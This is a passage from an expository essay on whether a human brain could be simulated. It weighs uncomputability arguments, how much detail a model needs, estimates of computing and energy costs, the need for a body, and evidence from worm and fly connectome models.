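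Faizal and colleagues also rely on Penrose's claim that humans can grasp truths that no algorithm can reach, so their argument has the same weaknesses as his. Even if black holes contained something uncomputable, it would not follow that neurons do.

### What would show that a process is uncomputable

No finite set of observations could establish that a process is uncomputable, because some program can reproduce any finite list of results. The philosopher Tim Maudlin used this point against Penrose, arguing that some program could produce everything a person ever says or does, since all of it is finite. Penrose replies that by the same reasoning astronomers could never learn anything from the motions of the planets, because a large enough table could contain all their data.

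Penrose has a good reply, which compares uncomputability to determinism. Nobody can observe either one directly. Physicists called the classical world deterministic because Newton's theory passed many tests and its equations turned out to be deterministic. Scientists could likewise have good reason to believe in an uncomputable process if a precise theory made many successful predictions and mathematicians proved that its equations had uncomputable consequences. Penrose concedes that he is at a disadvantage because nobody has discovered the theory he expects.

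Nayebi describes two common objections to proposed hypercomputers, which are useful for judging such a theory. Many proposals depend on a hidden infinity, such as a quantity with unlimited precision. Others do not explain how the physical process would produce uncomputable results. Penrose's proposal has the second problem, since he does not say which uncomputable function the collapse would follow or how a neuron would use it.

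To support Penrose's account of the brain, experimenters would have to show several things about living neurons:

- Superpositions of many tubulins last long enough to affect signalling.
- Gravity ends them before the surroundings do.
- The state that nature selects changes which neurons fire.
- The selections follow a pattern that no program with a source of random numbers could reproduce.

Only the last of these would count against simulation in principle, and it would be the hardest to establish. Suppose a piece of brain tissue correctly answered a hundred yes-or-no questions about whether programs ever stop. The chance of guessing them all correctly would be about one in 10^30, but an ordinary program might answer them too. Harder questions would not help, because a longer program could answer those as well. Experimenters would still need a theory that explained how the tissue could answer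 every such question.

The pattern of the selections would also have to matter. If the selections passed every statistical test for randomness and neurons responded to them only as noise, a programmer could replace them with random numbers and get the same range of behaviour. Penrose has to deny that this substitution would work, because he uses the selections to explain how mathematicians recognise truths.

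## How much detail a simulated brain needs

Replacing random molecular events with random numbers already leaves out detail, as does simulating a storm without following each air molecule. How much detail a brain simulation can omit largely determines whether anyone could build a computer to run it. A coarse model needs less arithmetic than supercomputers already perform, but a model of every molecule would take far longer than the age of the universe to run.

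### Where a model can stop

Sandberg and Bostrom explain scale separation as a kind of uncoupling. When two processes differ enough in size or speed, someone can predict the larger or slower one without following the smaller or faster one. To put this more exactly, let *x* be the detailed state of a system and *C*(*x*) a coarser description of it. A programmer can work with the coarse description alone if there is an update rule *F* such that

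C(x(t+1)) ≈ F(C(x(t))).

Any two detailed states that look the same in the coarse description must still look nearly the same one step later. If chance is involved, they must lead to nearly the same probabilities.

Computer chips meet this condition. Suppose a NOT gate treats any input below 0.4 volts as 0 and any input above 0.6 volts as 1, and its output is always close to 0 or 1 volt. Inputs of 0.05 and 0.2 volts both give an output of about 1 volt, so the difference between them never reaches the next gate. Programs that emulate old computers can therefore leave out the currents.

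In a turbulent fluid, large eddies break up into smaller ones, which break up in turn, and the small eddies affect the large ones. There is no gap in the range of sizes below which a model could leave out the smaller eddies. In the standard theory, a grid fine enough to capture every eddy needs roughly Re^(9/4) points, where Re, the Reynolds number, compares the fluid's momentum with its internal friction. For water flowing at one metre per second through a pipe one metre wide, Re is about a million, so the grid needs about 30 trillion points.

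Engineers often estimate the average effect of small eddies well enough to design pipes and aircraft. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore slightly overstate the problem when they say that, without scale separation, large-scale prediction is impossible unless the simulation includes the entire small scale. Turbulence also has a cut-off. Friction smooths out the flow below the size of the smallest eddies, so nobody has to simulate individual water molecules. Similarly, a brain might have no cut-off between whole cells and proteins but have one at a smaller scale.

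Sandberg and Bostrom write that proof that the brain has no cut-off would show that whole brain emulation is infeasible. They also think that simulating every particle would plausibly be enough. These views are compatible if "infeasible" refers to computers that people could build. Without a cut-off, any coarse model would leave out causes that matter, and no ordinary computer of realistic size could follow every particle.

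### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which a programmer could model a brain, adapted from a scheme by John Fiala. They estimate the computing power each level needs by multiplying the number of items in the model, the arithmetic operations needed to update each item and the number of updates per second. At level 5, for example, they divide each of 10^11 neurons into 10^4 compartments, small sections that each have a single voltage. With 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates per second, the total is 10^22 operations per second.

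LineShine, the fastest supercomputer in the November 2026 TOP500 ranking, performed about 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second on the standard test, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The last column of the table shows how long LineShine would take to simulate one second of brain activity if it could keep up that speed.

| Level | What the model contains or adds | Operations per second of brain activity | Time on LineShine |
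|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | Abstract units that process information | No estimate | – |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Brain regions and the connections between them | No estimate | – |
| 3. Population model | Groups of neurons, with activity averaged over time | 10^15 | 0.5 milliseconds |
| 4. Spiking network | Individual spikes and changing synapses | 10^18 | 0.5 seconds |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a cell | 10^22 | 1.3 hours |
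| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 53 days |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes | 10^26 | 1.4 years |
| 8. Protein complexes | The ways proteins join together | 10^27 | 14 years |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Their locations and the cell's internal geometry | 10^30 | 14,000 years |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and random motion of every molecule | 10^43 | 10^17 years |
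| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | No estimate | – |

These figures are very rough. Sandberg and Bostrom's numbers for level 4 multiply to 10^19, ten times the total they print. At that higher total, LineShine would run about five times slower than a real brain. At level 10, simulating one second of brain activity would take about ten million times the age of the universe.

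The coarse levels take little computing power to run but are hard to write. To build a level 1 model, a programmer has to know what each part of the brain computes, and nobody fully knows this. A level 10 model requires little knowledge beyond basic mechanics, but it requires the position of every molecule. The middle levels require less knowledge of what the brain computes than level 1 and less physical data than level 10.

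In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants favoured levels 4 to 6, from spiking networks to cell chemistry. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9, although later ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once researchers understood the basics. Fiala thought capturing what makes one brain different from another would take at least level 4, and probably level 6 or finer. The poll is weak evidence about how much detail is needed, because it recorded the guesses of a small group, many of whom were already interested in brain emulation.

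Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the question as "unresolved" and say that only experiments can answer it. They concentrate on the electrical activity of single neurons, the connections between neurons, and the molecules that distinguish types of cell and synapse. This is roughly the range of detail the workshop favoured. They rule out simulating every atom for the foreseeable future. Such simulations usually cover less than a few millionths of a second, even on special hardware, while ion channels can take thousandths of a second or longer to open and close.

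Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computation needed for two kinds of model, a simpler one that treats each neuron as a single point and a more complex one that gives it five compartments. Both fall between levels 4 and 5, but five compartments is far fewer than the 10,000 that Sandberg and Bostrom assume. With 86 billion neurons of five compartments each, Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5 calculation gives about 4 × 10^18 operations per second, not counting the synapses, which is only about twice LineShine's speed. The computation needed for "electrophysiology" can thus vary more than a thousandfold, depending on how finely the programmer divides each cell.

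### The estimates and today's computers

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked the easier question of how much computing would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. After consulting more than 30 experts and comparing four methods, Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations per second was more likely than not to be enough. One method estimated the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. For the signals between neurons and for learning, this gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith argued that including the brain's other signalling processes would not raise these figures much.

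LineShine is about 22 times faster than the top of that range. If Carlsmith was right, processing speed has not been the main obstacle for several years. But a program could match human performance without reproducing what happens inside a brain, so we cannot infer from these figures how much computing an emulation needs.

Memory and communication may be bigger obstacles than arithmetic. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a level 4 model needs about 8 petabytes of memory. El Capitan, the second-fastest machine in the ranking, has enough processing speed for their printed estimate but only about 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. By their comparison, El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing speed of the Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer from 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

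Moving data also takes time. Xinhua reports that LineShine reached only 0.022 × 10^18 operations per second on a second test that fetches much more data from memory, a hundredth of its headline speed. A brain simulation has a similar problem, because each spike may have to reach thousands of synapses stored on different processors.

Programmers can avoid some of this work by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. A synapse that receives two spikes a second then needs two updates a second instead of 10,000. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this reduces computation by a couple of orders of magnitude, though it works less well for detailed neuron models whose voltages change all the time.

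The 2008 forecasts were too optimistic about hardware. On the faster of the two trends Sandberg and Bostrom considered, a billion dollars would have bought enough processing power for level 5 by about 2022, but in late 2026 the fastest machine in the ranking is still about 4,500 times too slow. The ranking usually leaves out companies' machine-learning clusters. Some of these are faster, but their advertised speeds are generally for less precise arithmetic.

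### How complicated one neuron is

Some evidence suggests that simple neuron models are good enough. Eugene Izhikevich compared how well different models reproduce the firing patterns of real neurons, such as regular spikes and bursts. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations reproduced 19 of the features he listed and took about 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond. His own model, which has only two variables, reproduced 21 with 13 operations. Sandberg and Bostrom see such models as a possible shortcut. However, the comparison covered only the spikes from the cell body, not how a neuron combines thousands of inputs along its branches.

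A neuron's branches, called dendrites, make it harder to imitate. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units, to imitate a detailed computer model of a large neuron in the rat cortex. Given the inputs to all the model neuron's synapses, a network needed five to eight layers to predict to the millisecond when the neuron would spike.

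Most of this complexity came from NMDA receptors, which let current through only if a neurotransmitter has bound to them and the voltage around them has already risen. Neighbouring synapses that are active together can therefore have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer (one between the inputs and the output) was enough.

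This result counts against treating a neuron as a point that adds up its inputs. It also shows that a programmer can replace the physics inside a neuron with something quite different and still predict its spikes, which scale separation at the level of whole cells would require. But the networks imitated a computer model, not a living cell, so the experiment cannot show whether that model left out something important. The model neuron also did not learn, and the trained network might have made wrong predictions if the neuron's synapses had changed strength or its ion channels had responded to a drug.

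Dividing each neuron into a modest number of compartments may be a reasonable compromise. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers think that two to five are enough in many situations to capture how the dendrites and the cell body affect each other, though very detailed models might need hundreds. A level 3 model that averaged over groups of neurons looks riskier, because it could miss the effect of a single neuron. An experiment mentioned earlier found that an animal's decision can depend on whether one neuron is stimulated.

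### Glia, diffusing chemicals, electric fields and genes

Milinkovic and Aru object to models made only of spikes and synapses, which raises the question of what else to include. Most of the candidates are real effects, but researchers know much less about how strongly they affect a person's behavior.

Neuroscientists long thought that glia only supported neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom cite experiments in which calcium waves spread between glial cells and affected nearby neurons, and in which glia excited or inhibited neurons by releasing neurotransmitters. If these effects turn out to be important and fine-grained, the simulation will have to include glia. Sandberg and Bostrom expect this to increase the memory required at least tenfold. The arithmetic would increase less, because calcium levels in glia change over seconds, not milliseconds.

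Some chemicals drift between cells without crossing a synapse. Nitric oxide, a small molecule that passes easily through membranes, can travel 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres. In simulations, the dopamine from a single release was detectable up to 20 micrometres away, and half of it was gone after about 100 milliseconds. A sphere of that radius would contain about 17,500 synapses at the density Zanichelli and colleagues report for a block of mouse cortex. A wiring diagram does not show which of those synapses the dopamine affects, so the programmer also needs a map of the space between cells.

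Neuropeptides, small signalling proteins, can act for even longer because the brain has no specific mechanism for clearing them. Worms that lack particular neuropeptides behave abnormally in many ways, and in fruit flies neuropeptides help to regulate feeding, aggression and sleep. Researchers do not know how much these chemicals contribute to information processing overall. Sandberg and Bostrom still think an emulation probably has to include all such chemical modulation, because it clearly affects mood, learning, perception and consciousness. They counted more than 200 known modulators in 2008 and expected researchers to find more.

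The case for including electric fields is weaker. When neurons are tightly packed, the current from one cell's spike can flow through its neighbours and make them more or less likely to fire. Sandberg and Bostrom expect this to matter only in certain places, such as the smell system and nerves that have lost their insulation. They also note that everyday external electric fields seem to have little effect on the nervous system. To include the effect everywhere, a programmer could divide the brain into about 1.4 trillion cubes, each 10 micrometres wide, and calculate the field in each one. This would take about 10 terabytes of memory, roughly a thousandth of what the rest of a level 5 model needs, but about as much processing as a detailed model of every neuron and glial cell.

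Changes in gene activity take minutes to hours. They contribute to long-term memory and drive the daily body clock, so a model with fixed gene activity might work for a short conversation but fail over a week. Nobody knows whether simpler learning rules could replace a model of gene activity. New neurons grow even more slowly, and Sandberg and Bostrom suggest ignoring their growth in an emulation that only has to be accurate for a few days. They compare an emulation whose synapses never changed to a severely confused person who cannot form new memories.

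Slow processes take less computation to simulate than the figures in the table. The figure of 10^25 for level 6 is based on updating every chemical concentration 10,000 times a second. If the computer updated them once a second, the chemistry would take only 10^21 operations per second, a tenth of what the electrical model at level 5 needs. Some chemical changes inside synapses are too fast for this, but many are not. The computer would need just as much memory, because it would still have to store 10^18 concentrations, about a hundred times as many numbers as at level 5.

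To find out which details a simulation can omit, Sandberg and Bostrom propose building the most detailed model possible of a small piece of brain and removing one feature at a time until the model's behaviour noticeably changes. If removing glial calcium made no difference, for example, larger models could omit it. This would work only if the detailed model were accurate, which researchers would have to check against living tissue. The answer would also depend on what they want to reproduce, because a feature that doesn't affect sleep rhythms might still affect how someone learns.

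### The argument from energy

The philosopher Paul Thagard doubts that anyone can separate thinking from its material so easily. In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022), he argues that all real information processing needs energy, and that the amount depends on the material doing the processing. Brains have a tight energy budget. A theory that treats the material as irrelevant therefore ignores the energy needs of real thinking systems. Thagard concludes that substrate independence gives little support to claims that people could transfer minds into computers.

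Rough figures show why energy matters in practice. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while El Capitan uses about 30 million watts to perform 1.74 × 10^18 operations per second. At the same efficiency, a level 4 simulation running in real time would need about 17 million watts, and a level 5 simulation about 170 billion, roughly a third of average US electricity consumption. Running the level 5 simulation more slowly would reduce the power but not the total energy. Each simulated second would still take about 47 megawatt-hours, as much electricity as four or five American homes use in a year.

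Thagard's argument is a serious objection to the claim that a detailed simulation is practical on present hardware. It does not show that such a simulation is impossible, because more efficient chips or simpler models would reduce the energy needed, and a computer with unlimited resources could run it anyway. The argument also does not imply that a simulation must use energy as the brain does. A pocket calculator could simulate a windmill on a tiny battery. Similarly, if neurons behave differently when they run short of oxygen or glucose, the programmer can include the levels of each as numbers in the simulation's state.

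The brain's small energy budget can support the case for a coarse model. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, Ralph Merkle used the energy needed to send spikes along nerve fibres to estimate that a brain performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. In 2002 Thagard suggested a much higher figure, 10^23, because individual protein molecules might act as computing elements. Merkle's method could miss chemical processes that use very little energy, so it does not rule out Thagard's figure. But Sandberg and Bostrom question even larger estimates, which are based on microtubules. They argue that if parts smaller than a neuron could compute so much, it would be puzzling that animals evolved large brains full of neurons, which use so much energy.

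### Whether a brain needs its body

Even a perfect model of a brain would be incomplete without a simulated body, because a real brain constantly exchanges signals with the body. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a programmer can leave out most of the body, which is plausible because the body affects the brain mainly through nerve fibres and the blood. A simulated body has to deliver the right signals and chemicals to the brain, but it does not have to reproduce every liver cell that helped produce them.

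A brain simulation should probably include the spinal cord. Besides relaying messages, the cord has circuits that help control standing and stepping, and these circuits learn. An emulation with someone else's spinal cord might be unable to move its simulated body properly for months while it adapted, much like a patient recovering from an injury. Including the person's own cord would take very little extra computing, because it has only about 13.5 million neurons, less than a thousandth of the brain's total.

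Blood chemistry also looks manageable. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the human body contains 2,000 to 2,500 small-molecule compounds, most of which change no faster than once every few seconds. Simple models of hormones and nutrients might be enough to make an emulation hungry or tired at the right times.

Engineers already simulate the mechanics of bodies. One model that Sandberg and Bostrom describe has simulated muscles, 200 rigid bones and more than 300 ways of moving, and it ran on an ordinary workstation in 2004. They estimate that simulating all the soft tissue of about 600 muscles would take roughly 10^14 operations per second, a ten-thousandth of their printed figure for a spiking brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that physics programs developed for robotics now make it easier to connect a simulated body to a simulated brain and a virtual environment.

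How closely the simulated body must match the original is more controversial, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe both sides. A person's motor skills depend on the length and weight of their own limbs, so a skilled pianist might play badly with someone else's simulated hands. Hormones and other chemicals from the body also affect temperament and drives. But people can lose limbs, receive transplanted organs or use artificial cochleas without losing their memories or becoming someone else.

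These examples suggest that an emulation could use a generic body if it only has to keep a person's memories and general character. They are weaker evidence that a brain could do without a body, because an amputee or a transplant patient still has a heartbeat, hormones and working senses. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore distinguish an "adequate" body, which gives the brain enough of the right kind of information to function, from a "convincing" one, which feels almost the same as the original. An adequate body would probably be enough for a first test, but the pianist would need something closer to a convincing one.

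## Whether the model and the starting state can be obtained

Even if neuroscientists knew how much detail a brain simulation needs, they would still have to obtain that detail. A spiking model needs a rule for every type of neuron, a strength for every synapse and a starting voltage for every cell. The argument from physics assumes these are available.

### Landgrebe and Smith's objection

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, accept that a computer could calculate how a brain changes if someone knew the brain's dynamics, but they deny that anyone can obtain the equations, the parameters (fixed values in the equations, such as a cell's time constant) or the starting values. A full physical description would need the Hamiltonian and the starting quantum state of about 10^26 interacting particles. It would also have to include the surroundings, with which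 the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Landgrebe and Smith mainly argue against the idea that machines will match human intelligence in general, and they discuss brain simulation because their opponents use it to argue that such machines must be possible.

They think the gap is permanent because organisms are "complex systems" in a technical sense. Such a system takes in energy, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed range of possible states. Its behaviour is also non-ergodic, which means the average over one long history can differ from the average over many parallel histories. They borrow an example from Ole Peters, in which each coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins five rounds and loses five ends up with 59% of the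 starting sum, and the wealth of almost everyone who keeps playing approaches zero.

Non-ergodic behaviour is a problem for a program that learns from examples, because the patterns it finds in past cases may not hold in later ones. A brain simulation built from measured parts instead calculates behaviour from the rules those parts follow. Anyone who knows the rule of the gamble can simulate it with random numbers, and the simulated players will lose their money just as real ones do. An ion channel in someone's brain likewise obeys the same physical laws after that person moves abroad, even if their behaviour changes completely. The simulation can also include changes in the brain itself, provided researchers discover the rules governing them.

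Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one of its possible histories and could not predict an open-ended environment. This is true, but a simulated brain only has to respond to whatever inputs arrive, as a real brain does, and does not have to predict its environment. They themselves write that human brains can respond suitably to such unpredictable situations without preparation, and a simulation with the same update rule could do the same.

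They also write that simulability in principle is compatible with the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. So they are describing a practical limit, although they expect it to be permanent. A limit in principle would require a law of nature that prevents anyone from measuring a brain well enough, and a large number of particles is not such a law. The number of quantities to measure also depends on the level of detail. If scale separation holds at the level of synapses, a programmer might need about 10^15 synaptic strengths, which is a hundred billion times fewer than 10^26.

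They accept that people can build partial models of complex systems for limited purposes. The dispute is therefore about whether a partial model of a brain could be accurate enough to reproduce a chosen target, such as the full range of human behaviour. General facts about complex systems cannot settle this, so the evidence has to come from attempts to model real nervous systems.

### Turing's secret program

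Turing's 1950 paper describes a small program he had written for the Manchester computer, which used only 1,000 units of storage. When given a sixteen-figure number, the program replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the program's response to untried numbers, and he suggested a thousand years as a reasonable time limit. At one reply every two seconds, an investigator could collect about 16 billion replies in that time, covering less than two millionths of the possible inputs.

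Turing was answering people who argued that humans cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. His program showed that behaviour can follow exact rules even if nobody can discover them by watching. He applied the figure of a thousand years only to the program. *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager* (Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues, 2017) extends the argument to the brain, which has tens of thousands of inputs and performs far more complicated calculations than the program does.

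An investigator who could read all 1,000 units of storage used by Turing's program would have the program itself. Neuroscientists can likewise measure spikes inside a brain, stimulate single cells and slice the tissue to trace its wiring. Thwaites and colleagues agree that internal measurements narrow the search, and that supercomputers can now test thousands of candidate equations a second, but they still expect a complete description to be very far off. Nobody knows how to write equations for most of what the mind does, such as understanding language, and there are too many possible equations to test. Even with Turing's 1,000 units of storage, there would be 2^1,000 possible programs, or about 10^301, if each unit held one binary digit.

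These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will soon write a model from a list of the brain's calculations, although Thwaites and colleagues conclude that modelling the brain mathematically is slow rather than impossible. The same reasons count less against copying the brain's parts. Someone who copies neurons accurately does not need an equation for understanding language, just as someone who copies Turing's 1,000 digits does not need to know what the program is for. Sandberg and Bostrom rely on this when they assume that knowledge of the parts and their interactions is enough. However, Turing's investigator would know that only the stored digits mattered, whereas neuroscientists are still finding out which features of a neuron they have to measure.

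### Copying one particular brain

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, points out that people can answer any practical obstacle to copying a brain by imagining better technology, such as brain-scanning nanorobots. A limit in principle would therefore have to come from the laws of physics. The only serious candidate he finds is the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, which implies that no machine can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state.

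Suppose a machine correctly copies any particle whose spin is definitely "up" or definitely "down", and someone gives it a particle in an equal superposition of the two. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine's output for a combination of states is the same combination of its outputs for each state. It therefore produces a superposition of "both up" and "both down", and the two particles always agree when someone measures whether each is up or down. Two true copies of the original would be independent and would disagree half the time, so the machine has not copied the superposition.

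Measuring the particle first does not help, because the measurement gives a single result, "up" or "down", and the rest of the information about the amplitudes is lost. Quantum teleportation can transfer an unknown state to another particle, but it destroys the original state. The theorem does not apply to a state that someone knows how to prepare, because they can prepare it again.

Under the no-cloning theorem, an unknown quantum state cannot be copied perfectly, and nobody knows the exact quantum state of a living brain. But a scanner can record which neurons connect, how large each synapse is and which proteins it contains without copying any quantum state, just as a photocopier can copy a page without reproducing the state of every atom in the ink. The theorem prevents copying a person's brain only if something important about that person depends on quantum details that a scanner cannot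 record. It also applies only to simulating a particular brain, which Aaronson distinguishes from simulating something brain-like that could pass for a person in conversation.

Such details might matter, according to Aaronson, because a single photon could alter the path of a few molecules near a sodium channel, which might make a neuron fire. Chaos could then spread the effect to other neurons. A program can imitate ordinary quantum randomness of this kind with random numbers. He therefore considers a stronger possibility, that some quantum states, which he calls "freebits", come from the early universe and have never passed through an event that an observer could have measured. Nobody could then know even the probabilities of what those states would do. If freebits affected people's decisions, an emulation of a particular person might get the probabilities of that person's choices wrong,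 and so fail even Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard.

Aaronson suggests that photons left over from the early universe, which still reach people on Earth, might carry freebits, but he raises two problems. The photons set out about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, so their states may not go back far enough, and a person deep in a mine would be shielded from them. He is sceptical of the whole picture but regards the question as open. To test it, researchers would have to find out how long a microscopic change takes to alter brain activity, and whether the change leaves other traces that an observer could measure.

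There is no evidence that freebits exist, and people keep their memories and character even though heat constantly disturbs the molecules in their brains. The no-cloning theorem is a problem only if scale separation fails all the way down to the quantum level, and even then only for copying particular people.

### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Schons reports in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that sceptics complain there is "still no convincing digital worm". According to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, the engineer Giovanni Idili announced on 1 January 2010 that he planned to simulate the whole worm brain, and by early 2011 he and the neuroscientist Stephen Larson had assembled a team for what became the OpenWorm project. Models based on the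 wiring, some with simulated bodies, now reproduce specific behaviours, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, but nobody has reproduced everything the worm does.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the wiring predicts the worm's signals. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a focused beam of light and glow more brightly when active. In 113 of these worms, they stimulated one neuron at a time, usually every 30 seconds, and recorded how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 pairs, or 6%, had a reliable connection by a strict statistical test.

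They then built a computer model from the map, using the number of synapses to set the strength of each connection and gene activity to decide whether it excited or inhibited. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But across all the pairs, the model's predictions of response size were worse than guessing the average for every pair. The agreement remained poor even when the team adjusted the strength and direction of every mapped connection to fit the measurements.

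Part of the reason is that worm neurons also release neuropeptides and other chemicals that bypass the synapses and sometimes act in less than a second. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that cannot release these chemicals normally. The wiring predicted the mutants' signals somewhat better, though still poorly.

These results weaken the assumption that a connectome is enough to determine a model's parameters, but they do not suggest that the worm's neurons do anything uncomputable. They also support the answer to Turing's challenge, because the measured responses predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy did. Stimulating the parts of a nervous system gives researchers information that they cannot get from its outward behaviour or its wiring.

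Others have since used these measurements to improve their models. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a model that keeps to the known wiring but takes the strength of each connection from the stimulation experiments. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* focuses on the neurons that control forward and backward movement. Without a stimulus, its simulated neurons settle into a state that favours moving forward, as other researchers have found in real worms. Still, a 2026 study, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* attributes this to a lack of data, because existing recordings are too small to model the whole worm.

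### The wiring of a fly

The fruit fly's brain is several hundred times larger than the worm's, but models of it have done surprisingly well. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons using a connectome with about 50 million synaptic connections. Each neuron follows the same kind of leaky equation as the simple neuron that was compared with a windmill. Its time constant is 20 milliseconds, and its input, *g*, fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds.

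When a neuron spikes, the program adds 0.275 mV to the receiving neuron's *g* for every synapse between the two, or subtracts it if the synapses are inhibitory. Suppose one neuron excites another through 100 synapses. A single spike raises the second neuron's voltage by at most 4.3 mV, with the peak about 9 milliseconds after the spike arrives. The threshold is 7 mV above the resting voltage, so one spike isn't enough to make the second neuron fire, but two arriving together would be.

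The 0.275 mV figure was the only value the team was free to adjust. They took the other electrical values from earlier experiments and models, and used a program's predictions of each neuron's transmitter to decide which synapses were inhibitory. They did not train the model to produce any behaviour.

Their main test concerned feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, a motor neuron called MN9 helps extend its proboscis, the tube the fly eats with. In the model, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made MN9 fire in every run. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

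The team also compared the model with living flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 of these types would make MN9 fire, and 10 of the 11 did make the flies extend the proboscis. So did 4 of the other 95. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but always guessing "no effect" would have been right about 92, since only 14 types had any effect. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues checked, the model was right 91% of the time. Leaving out this experiment lowers the figure to 84%, which is probably the fairer measure.

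The model predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions. This was a new finding, as other researchers had suggested that these neurons attract flies to mild salt. The model also identified the main neurons that earlier experiments had linked to flies cleaning their antennae.

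The model missed a cell type that seems to work by inhibiting an inhibitor, probably because the simulated neurons are silent until stimulated, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model was also wrong about a type that appears to use neuropeptides, which it leaves out. It also omits the shapes of neurons, direct electrical connections between them, and internal states such as hunger.

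These results support scale separation for two simple behaviours, because a model that treats every neuron as an identical point predicted much of what real neurons do. They also support the assumption that knowledge of the parts can be enough, since nobody built an account of how feeding works into the model. They are weaker evidence for fly behaviour in general, which also depends on learning, mood and recent experience.

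The fly and worm results conflict less than they seem to. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about well-studied circuits, and warned that the model's exact firing rates were unlikely to be right. Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons, which is a much harder test. The 2026 review *Connectomes* describes such a simulation as "a twin of the wiring", run in a single state with assumed dynamics, not a twin of the living brain.

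### A fly brain in a simulated body

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, and released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating. Philip Shiu, the first author of the 2024 study, is its head of engineering. The company explained the design in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain is essentially the 2024 model, with an existing model of the fly's visual system attached. The body, also an existing model, has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator. The program repeats four steps:

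1. Events in the virtual world, such as contact with sugar or dust, activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates the next 15 milliseconds of activity.
3. Activity in a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body sets the fly's speed and direction, or starts cleaning or feeding.
4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

Much of the virtual fly's behaviour comes from outside the brain model. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, but the program uses only a handful. The leg movements come from separate controllers that learned to imitate walking flies, and the team chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. Visual signals reach the brain model but have little effect on what the virtual fly does, and Eon Systems calls them somewhat "decorative". The simulation mostly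 leaves out hormones and internal states, and the virtual fly cannot learn from experience.

Critics responded within weeks. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment in which Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body. They used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to teach an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked even though a worm's connectome was driving it. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, said that any random network connected to the body in Eon's way might also produce a walking fly. Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to check this.

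This is a strong objection to treating realistic walking as evidence that the brain model is accurate. It applies less to feeding, because the 2024 study had shown that shuffling the connections stopped the simulated feeding neuron from responding to sugar. Eon could answer the critics by running its virtual fly with a shuffled connectome and reporting which behaviours still occur. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly". The company also says its results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

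The demonstration is better evidence about the body than about the brain, because it supports Sandberg and Bostrom's assumption that a simulation also needs some parts of the body. It lacked, among other parts, the fly's nerve cord, which is roughly equivalent to a spinal cord and turns the brain's commands into coordinated steps. The team had to use trained controllers and guesswork in its place.

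### Mouse and human brains

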